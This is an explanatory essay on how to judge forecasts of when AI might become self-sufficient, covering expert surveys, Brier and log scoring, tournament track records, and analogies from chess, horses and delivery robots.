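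A financial interest doesn't make a forecast false, and people can also profit from saying that AI will need us, as Mercor's chief executive does. The panel's industry members forecast much like everyone else on it, which is some evidence that working in the industry doesn't by itself lead people to predict early dates. But only 20 of those 76 members worked for one of five leading AI companies, and the heads of such companies have publicly predicted much earlier dates than the panel did. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

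### What a reader can infer

A median is only the middle answer. A median of 2050 could come from a panel in which everyone expects 2050, or from one split equally between 2035 and 2065.

Expert opinion can still help check a particular claim. Someone who adopted the panel's figures would give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. Self-sufficient AI also needs working robots, mines and factories, so they would probably give it less than a 20% chance by early 2036. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not by then. The panel's figures are therefore some evidence against her date, but not very strong evidence, because the question fits Shanteau's conditions so badly.

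Neither of the big surveys measures how many experts think AI will *always* need people. The panel's question stops at 2100 and leaves out physical work, so the 20% who remain after 2100 can't be counted as holding that view. The curves in the AI Impacts survey reach 100% whatever the respondents believe, so they can't be used as evidence that experts reject it.

The spread of experts' answers is often more informative than the median. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, a reader with no reason to prefer one expert over another should have a forecast range about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. Formal models don't remove the disagreement. Grace and colleagues list several that estimate when human-level or transformative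 AI will arrive, with median dates ranging from 2052 to after 3000.

Wide disagreement among experts is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain, whether their answer is 2035 or "never", because many well-informed people have looked at similar evidence and reached different conclusions. But it doesn't mean the truth is in the middle. For example, *Introducing LEAP* reports that a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less. The true share could be close to either figure.

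We can measure part of the error by comparing answers to differently worded questions. If the questions about tasks and occupations describe roughly the same event, 2047 and 2116 can't both be right, and at least one must be wrong by more than 34 years. Estimates of very small probabilities can be even more sensitive to wording. Bouchard cites an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which respondents estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

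Even if a survey question consistently skews the answers, asking it again unchanged can show how opinion has moved. The 2022 and 2023 surveys defined high-level machine intelligence in the same way, and the forecast date moved from 2060 to 2047. AI researchers had evidently changed their minds in the fourteen months between the surveys, during which ChatGPT was released.

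## Does a good forecasting record carry over to this question?

When experts disagree, one way to choose between them is to check whose earlier forecasts came true. Ajeya Cotra came third among 421 people who forecast how far AI would advance in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. She also thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient by early 2036. Her success over one year is a reason to trust her about the next ten only to the extent that forecasting test scores is like forecasting mines and factories.

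### Two ways to score a forecast

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, she wasn't exactly wrong, so we need a way of measuring how far off she was. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and anybody who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic (log) score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast again scores 0, and worse forecasts score further below 0.

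A forecaster can't expect to improve either score by exaggerating or hedging. If she believes an event has probability q but announces p, she expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Her expected log score is also best when p equals q.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians. In 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts, who specialise in the subject of the question, had given it 8.6%.

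| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) | Somebody who said 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, given the gold | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Log score, given the gold | −3.77 | −2.45 | −0.69 |
| Brier score if AI had missed gold | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| Log score if AI had missed gold | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.69 |

Both groups did much worse than a forecast of 50% would have. But the experts gave the actual result about 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in the experts' favour. The difference of 1.32 between their log scores is the same evidence, since e^1.32 is about 3.7. A reader who previously thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI should now be about 79% confident that the experts are.

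We can't conclude much more than that from one event. When a perfectly calibrated person gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them happens, so the superforecasters may just have been unlucky. If AI had missed the gold medal, the result would have favoured the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.07, and it would take about twenty such results to cancel out the gold. A record of forecasts about unlikely events therefore depends heavily on whether one or two of them happen.

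The choice of score matters most for people who say "never". If they mean a probability of zero, their Brier score for the gold medal is 1, only slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.95. But their log score is infinitely bad, so no number of later successes can make up for it.

### What the 2022 tournament found

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group had given to the results AI later achieved.

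| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But we can only multiply them if the results are independent, and all four depend on how quickly language models improved. Someone who underestimated that would probably get all four wrong. The correct combined ratio is more than 3.7 but probably far less than 65.

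The results for climate technology give another reason for caution. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress rapidly.

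Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

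The institute also checked whether the most accurate forecasters held particular views about long-range dangers, such as the risk of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So deferring to the best short-range forecasters wouldn't lead a reader to any particular long-range view. The tournament may have missed a modest link, because 38 questions don't separate good forecasters from average ones very well.

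Epoch AI found much the same among the 421 people who forecast AI's progress in 2025. About half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and the rest expected this later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One explanation is that people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that such AI is decades away, differ mainly over how much closer success on tests brings AI to doing everything. If both expect the same scores, those scores give no reason to favor one view over the other, however accurately either of them forecasts. Cotra's third place is good evidence that she understands how AI is progressing. It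 is much weaker evidence that she is right about 2036, because someone who shared Timothy B. Lee's doubts about robots could have made the same forecasts for 2025.

### Which way forecasts of AI have missed

Even if a good record doesn't favor one view of the long run, forecasters might share an error that we could correct for. They have often underestimated AI's scores on tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters thought scores as high as those models later got were very unlikely. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

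Forecasts of other quantities have been too high. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 69 questions with known answers from a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias. Despite the prize money, the forecasts were only slightly better than treating every answer in the allowed range as equally likely. Prieto doubts that all the questions were relevant, since some of the computing power was in supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

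The 2025 survey had a similar mixture of errors.

| What people forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
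| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters.

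In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel, superforecasters and the public about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This already exceeded the public's median and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The survey stayed open for another three days, so a few people may have answered after seeing the result.

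The panel also forecast when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Forecasts of longer horizons may be hard to score, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

The best-known forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, published in 2025, in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, but it depends on how they combine the results, and averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them into categories had already given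 75% in February. Progress on the time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have been somewhat too slow. In January she named five tasks she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about 20%. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly managed two of the five likelier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the Olympiad's hardest problem, and probably a third, making a simple story-based game. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for a hundred guests, but it had arguably managed one of the five harder tasks, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, although it might still have struggled to write the paper.

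A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to manage about four of the more likely tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, so this is a good record with four months to go. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she didn't think this should automatically raise her probability of more extreme outcomes. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

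Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies expected progress slightly too soon, and a reader would have done well to allow six to 18 months for whatever they expected within six. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that this kind of success mostly consists of predicting how AI performs on tests. He calculates that models reach 80% reliability only on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the original *AI 2027* curve implies tasks more than a hundred times as long.

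Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, but that doesn't justify making every predicted date earlier. They have often overestimated other things, including the two physical technologies in the 2022 tournament, both of which needed people to build expensive equipment on a large scale. Self-sufficient AI needs a great deal of expensive equipment too. Two technologies are too few to justify making Cotra's date later, but they are a reason not to make it earlier just because models did better than expected at mathematics.

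### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

Some AI forecasts by people with good records are now old enough to check. In 1955, the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop proposed that ten men could make significant progress in two months on getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The organisers were as well qualified as anyone to judge this. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, Nathaniel Rochester had designed one of IBM's first computers, and John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had both worked on the mathematics of thought. Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast at the time.

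The organisers were wrong by decades about how long the work would take. They had seen computers do difficult calculations and had no reason to suspect that understanding ordinary English would be much harder. As late as 2014, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had completed any of the tasks in the proposal. Today's models use language fluently and prove theorems that mathematicians couldn't, so the organisers were right that a machine could do these things.

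Hubert Dreyfus made the opposite mistake. He had no background in AI when he wrote *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation in 1965, and he ridiculed the field so harshly that many researchers ignored him. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, that decent chess computers were still a long way off, and that the ambiguity of human language would cause serious trouble. He was right on all three points, largely for the right reasons. But he also suspected that computers were near the limit of what they could do, and concluded that nobody could yet work directly towards building an intelligent machine. He thought researchers would eventually have to look beyond digital computers.

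In the mid-1970s, anyone choosing whom to trust by their record would have picked Dreyfus over the Dartmouth organisers. That choice would have worked for a few years but not for the next fifty, because Dreyfus understood why the methods of 1965 would fail but couldn't know from that what methods people would invent later. His example should worry anyone who uses a sceptic's record of correctly saying "not yet" to support "never". It should also worry anyone who relies on an optimist's record, because forecasting the next few years of an existing method is different from knowing how far that method can go.

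In a 1999 book, Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments in random order. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers rated 27% of the statements true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and couldn't classify the rest. When Kurzweil had his predictions reviewed, 102 of 108 (94%) were correct by one count and 127 of 147 (86%) by another, compared with the 42% that the volunteers rated true or weakly true.

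Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. The difference between the two assessments troubles them more, because it suggests that Kurzweil doesn't learn much from his mistakes. They would therefore give more weight to the trend he used, the exponential growth of computing, than to his judgement. Some forecasters grade themselves less generously, as Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% shows. The State of AI Report (2026), which ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts.

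### How many forecasts it takes to expose overconfidence

A count of hits and misses doesn't show whether forecasters are overconfident unless they also said how sure they were. Even when they did, a short record can hide a lot of overconfidence. Suppose two people each make ten claims and say they are 95% sure of every one. One is perfectly calibrated. The other is right only 80% of the time. If the claims are independent, the chances that all ten come true are:

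- 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for the calibrated person
- 0.80¹⁰, or about 11%, for the overconfident one

The calibrated forecaster is therefore about 5.6 times as likely as the overconfident one to get ten out of ten. If we initially thought a forecaster was equally likely to be either, we would still give a 15% chance that this record came from someone who is wrong four times as often as they admit.

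Fifty claims are enough to tell the calibrated person from the overconfident one fairly reliably. We would expect two or three misses from the calibrated person and ten from the overconfident one. If we distrust anyone with six or more misses, we will wrongly distrust the calibrated person about 4% of the time and catch the overconfident one about 95% of the time.

Collecting fifty independent forecasts is much harder for the future of AI than for football matches. Someone could make fifty predictions today about what machines will do in 2036, but most of the outcomes would be correlated. If robots improve quickly, they will run more warehouses, mines and power stations, so a person who is wrong about robots will be wrong about all three. The fifty predictions might count as only four or five independent ones, and we would have to wait ten years to check them.

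Small probabilities take even longer to test. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts put it at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, so we will have learned almost nothing about which group to trust.

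### Forecasts made decades ahead

Most of the evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from questions that are settled within about a year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters could judge events 60 days away. But Cotra's date is more than 3,000 days away, and the end of Lee's twenty years is about 7,000 days away.

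The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the tournaments that identified superforecasters, has also studied much longer forecasts. He and his colleagues scored judgements that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can still help with forecasts decades ahead, at least in some subjects. But the researchers chose subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

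There are few other studies to compare this with. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found very few that anyone could score properly. Many forecasts were too vague to check or gave no probabilities, and their difficulty was often hard to judge. This is too little evidence to say with much confidence how accurate such forecasts usually are, or to conclude that they are usually wrong.

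Cotra's own long-range forecast, the Biological Anchors report of 2020, estimated how much computing power training AGI would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers could afford it. Her dates centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her assumptions have held up very well, including the steady growth of computing power and its importance to better AI, but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. She had already moved it to 2040 by 2022. We can't yet score the original forecast, because AGI hasn't arrived and the claim that she was twenty years out is only another forecast. But if the article is right, a forecaster can understand the causes of progress better than nearly all her critics and still miss the date by two decades.

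### Scoring people before the answer arrives

If the answer is decades away, forecasters have little reason to try hard to get it right, and nobody can tell who is good at it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy is slow and nearer events that could serve as proxies are hard to find. Researchers have proposed several substitutes.

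One method, called reciprocal scoring, scores people on how well they predict the forecasts of another group of experts. Suppose we want to know the chance that AI will run a chip factory without people by 2040. We ask two groups of good forecasters, keep them apart, and pay each person according to how closely she predicts the other group's median. She gets her score within weeks. If she expects the other group to think carefully and reach the right answer, her best strategy is to try to find the right answer too.

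Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting a shared mistake. A forecaster in 2022 might have believed AI had a 40% chance of reaching gold level at the Olympiad by 2025. If she correctly expected superforecasters to say about 2%, her best answer when predicting their forecast was 2%. She would have had an excellent score for three years, but anyone who used her answer as a probability would have been badly misled. The method can discourage carelessness, but it can't correct an error shared by a whole profession, and people worry about that kind of error when they disagree about whether AI will always need us.

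Another approach is to find nearer questions whose answers ought to change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would move their estimates the most. Cotra and Lee could do the same for self-sufficient AI by each writing down how far their dates would move if, by 2030, robots were doing nine-tenths of the repairs at an ordinary power station. They could then settle part of their disagreement about the 2030s and 2040s much sooner. This works only if the question bears on the distant outcome, and if the person who turns out to be wrong accepts the result instead of deciding afterwards that power stations weren't important.

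AI forecasters make a third method possible. Developers can give a model only information from before some past date and ask it about events that have since happened, which wouldn't work with a person who remembers them. So far they have mostly used this to improve near-term forecasts. In principle, somebody could train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it hundreds of questions about 2010, and learn in an afternoon how quickly its accuracy falls over twenty years. But the result would cover only that model and those twenty years, and a period in which machines began to do their own research might be much harder to predict.

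## When does an analogy support a forecast?

A forecaster's record over a year or two is a poor guide to the 2030s, so many people argue from one earlier case that looks similar. Some point to chess, where people could once improve a computer's moves but no longer can. Others point to horses, which engines replaced, or to the delivery robots and driverless cars that Timothy B. Lee has reported on. A single case can't show how often an outcome occurs, but it can show how a particular cause produces it. The case supports a forecast if the same cause will operate in the new situation.

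### From a known case to a new one

In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited. Mars, like Earth, orbits the sun, turns on its axis and has at least one moon, and since Earth supports life, perhaps Mars does too. Paul Bartha uses this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) to explain how arguments by analogy work. We know that two cases share some features and that one has a further feature, so we infer that the other has it too.

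The philosopher Mary Hesse wrote such arguments as a table with a column for each case. Reading across shows what the cases have in common, and reading down a column shows how that case's features are connected. Reid listed many similarities, but a moon and a daily rotation do little to explain why Earth has life. John Stuart Mill apparently rejected the argument because people knew so little about the other properties that might matter. Susan Stebbing, a later philosopher, found it "suggestive", since Reid concluded only that life was possible.

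We can't judge how strong an analogy is by counting similarities. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

Hesse required the two cases to have observable similarities, a causal connection between the shared features and the predicted one, and no known difference in whatever was essential to the original result. Bartha thinks observable similarities aren't always necessary, because mathematicians and physicists often argue well from shared structure alone. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) likewise defines an analogy by shared relations, whether or not the parts look alike. Mining looks nothing like chess, but the relation between worker and machine could be the same in both.

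Bartha also thinks that demanding a known cause is too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too, and he was right without knowing why. But Franklin could test his guess with an experiment. We can't do that for a long-range forecast, such as one about 2045, so we have to rely much more on understanding the cause.

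Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones, because it depends on the facts of each case. A few questions can at least show which facts to look for:

1. What happened in the known case, and what exactly does the analogy predict for the new one?
2. What caused the result in the known case?
3. What evidence is there that the same cause is at work in the new case?
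4. Would any known difference weaken or block that cause?
5. Could somebody pick another shared feature and predict the opposite?

If nobody can say what caused the original result, the analogy may still be a reason to look into the forecast, but it shouldn't much change how likely a reader thinks the forecast is.

### How long people could help a chess computer

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for years afterwards a person could still improve a computer's play. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, programs and teams of both. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that teams consistently came first, although the programs already played better than any human. Two American amateurs with three computers won one early event. Kasparov writes that they beat grandmasters and faster machines because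 they were so good at directing their programs' analysis (essay quoted in Los Thunderlads, *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*).

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later checked the moves from these tournaments with a stronger program. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared the teams' performances with a similar number by computers alone from the same years. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger program's choices. But when he ranked performances by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than computers alone. So people probably helped, though by less than the tournament victories suggest.

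By 2014 the teams' lead was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of 29 rounds, teams had won 24 games against programs playing alone, drawn 59 and lost 13. That is 56% of the points, an advantage of about 40 rating points. *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* (Jacobs) puts Stockfish, a leading program, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's best rating. If the teams and the programs were equally strong, 37 decisive games would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. The teams also had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came in those games.

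People may have kept an advantage for longest in correspondence chess, where a game can last more than a year and players may consult any program. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he used to win by finding strong moves that the programs of the time missed. Neural-network programs ended this approach in about two years. One of his wins in the final came from a clerical error, and a commenter in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* says his only other win came when an opponent quit. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, and every one was a draw (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

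A row of draws doesn't prove that people add nothing, because a slightly weaker side can draw every game if it avoids serious mistakes. Another commenter suggested a better test, playing Edwards and his computers against an ordinary program operated by a novice. Still, any advantage people add is too small to win games at the highest level. Programs now even choose which program to trust. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten differently trained AIs and plays better than AlphaZero alone, which was the strongest of its predecessors from Google DeepMind.

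Commentators disagree about when human help stopped mattering in chess. Gwern Branwen, quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), thought the era of human-computer teams had lasted "barely a decade". ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, written after AlphaZero appeared in 2017, still called a well-equipped team the strongest player on the planet. The results suggest that human help stopped mattering between 2014 and the early 2020s, roughly 17 to 25 years after Deep Blue.

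Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiments suggest why it stopped. They paired Maia, a program that imitates good amateurs, with Leela, which learned by playing itself. When their moves differed, a third program, the manager, chose between them. With partners of about equal strength, the better one scored 40% of the points alone, while a team with a trained manager scored 54%. An imaginary perfect manager, given how the game would go after each move, scored 80%. The researchers then made Leela much stronger. The perfect manager could still improve on Leela alone, which shows that Maia still had some better moves to offer. None of the realistic managers improved on Leela, because they couldn't identify which of Maia's moves to accept.

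### From the chessboard to the mine

Suppose somebody predicts that human help will become worthless in mines and chip factories, as it did in chess. This probably happened in chess because programs became so strong that nobody could tell when to overrule them. The same could happen in any job where machines get far enough ahead, so chess is a good reason to doubt that teams of people and machines will always beat machines alone.

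But chess programs got far ahead of people under unusually good conditions. AlphaZero started with only the rules, played against itself and was better than any human within 24 hours. Mining and chip-making differ from chess in ways that affect how quickly a machine can learn.

| | Chess | Mining and chip-making |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and fully known | Rock, materials and equipment vary and change |
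| Cost of a failed trial | Almost nothing | Possibly a flooded tunnel or a ruined batch of chips |
| Time until the result is known | Minutes or less | Often weeks or months |
| Physical upkeep | People do it | It is a large part of the job |

Good simulations could make trials cheaper, and a robot that learned general skills elsewhere might need fewer of them. But without evidence that this is happening, we can't use the 17 to 25 years between Deep Blue and the end of useful human help to estimate how long mining will take. The last row of the table matters most for self-sufficiency. Chess programs no longer need human advice, but they still need people to supply electricity and replace broken hardware.

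### Other lessons from the same game

People have also drawn quite different forecasts from chess. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* predicts that lawyers, doctors and engineers will keep their jobs and become much better at them by consulting AI, as chess players have. The Algorithmic Bridge stresses that machines keep improving until a person can only get in their way. Both describe chess accurately, since people play better than they used to but no longer help the strongest programs. Human players still have careers because spectators want to watch people. A patient who wants the right diagnosis may not care who provides it, so Persuasion's forecast needs a separate reason why customers would keep paying for a person.

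Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, expects people and AI to work together temporarily on tasks that have a factual answer, but thinks people will keep making judgements about values, such as what immigration policy should be. Chess is evidence only for the first prediction, because chess players don't have to decide what the goal of the game should be. Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, in Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, go further and predict from AI's victories in chess, Go and other tasks that it will eventually take every job. They expect the last one to be telling AI what people want, although that job would also disappear if humans died out.

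A reader objected that chess has limited options and hides nothing from the players. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess while it seemed to show that people and machines would be partners. This is a fair complaint about consistency, but it doesn't answer the objection. If chess is too simple to generalise from, it can't show whether partnership in other work will last or end.

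A difference between two cases weakens an analogy only if it affects what we are trying to predict. After Deep Blue's victory, some people predicted that chess would stay popular because we still hold footraces although cars are faster. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov called the analogy spurious, since cars don't help anyone run faster while computers do change how well people play chess. He was right about the difference, but it has little to do with whether people would lose interest in chess. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, finds chess more popular than ever, as the people who made the comparison had predicted.

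### Horses and comparative advantage

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. Farmers and carriers needed horses until tractors and trucks did the same work for less, and Leontief thought people's role in production would shrink in the same way. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules early in the twentieth century and about 3 million by 1960. Cutting the price of horse labor could not have kept the rest in work, because a horse that earns less than its feed costs isn't worth keeping.

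Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can inspect 100 chips or repair 10 pumps in an hour, while a person can inspect one chip or repair one pump. Each pump the person repairs gives the machine time to inspect 10 more chips, so it makes sense to employ the person even though the machine is better at both jobs.

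The principle doesn't say how much the person will earn. An employer won't pay more for a repair than it would cost to have a machine do it, so:

highest hourly wage = cost of a machine-hour × (person's hourly output / machine's hourly output)

If an hour of machine time costs $200, the person in the example can earn up to $20 an hour from repairs. If companies build so many machines that an hour costs $2, the limit falls to 20 cents. Horses also had a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but engines became so cheap and plentiful that the value of that work didn't cover the cost of the horses' feed.

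Leontief's side therefore has to assume that machines will be able to do nearly everything people are paid for, and that they will become so cheap that human work no longer covers the cost of living. Economists who expect people to keep good jobs have to assume either that machine time will stay scarce, perhaps because chips or electricity are limited, or that there will be some work machines can't do. They can also point out that horses couldn't learn a new trade, vote or own shares in a tractor company. Those differences matter for how people will live, though owning shares in a machine doesn't mean that your labour is needed to run it.

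Neither side's argument shows whether AI will *need* people. If the person in the example leaves, the machine can still repair the pumps, and the only loss is some inspections. Comparative advantage is a reason to keep people working alongside a machine that could manage without them. In the horse analogy, engines replaced horses only with help from people, who drove the tractors, drilled for the oil and repaired the engines. The analogy therefore shows that one kind of worker can become unnecessary, but it doesn't show that an economy can run without any workers.

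The analogy also supports a different forecast if we stop the story earlier. In the nineteenth century, railways increased the demand for horses, because goods had to be carried to and from the stations. A writer in 1880 could have argued from fifty years of experience that engines and horses complemented each other. People who expect AI to create more work for humans may be right, but machines can increase the demand for the animals or people that work with them for a while and then replace them, as happened to horses and human chess advisers.

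### Robots that worked and still spread slowly

Six years before his conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Lee visited George Mason University to see delivery robots from the company Starship, boxes on wheels that carried lunch across campus at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote an article saying they might soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee now treats them as a warning about physical machines in general. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype of a humanoid robot to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

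Lee says he doesn't know exactly why the robots spread slowly, but he suggests that engineers had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that the profit on each delivery was small. The analogy's value depends on which of these mattered most. A humanoid robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would have the same repair problem, but small profits are a much weaker reason to expect delays in chip-making. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, argues that automating a chip factory would be worth far more than delivering lunch. Cotra adds that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make.

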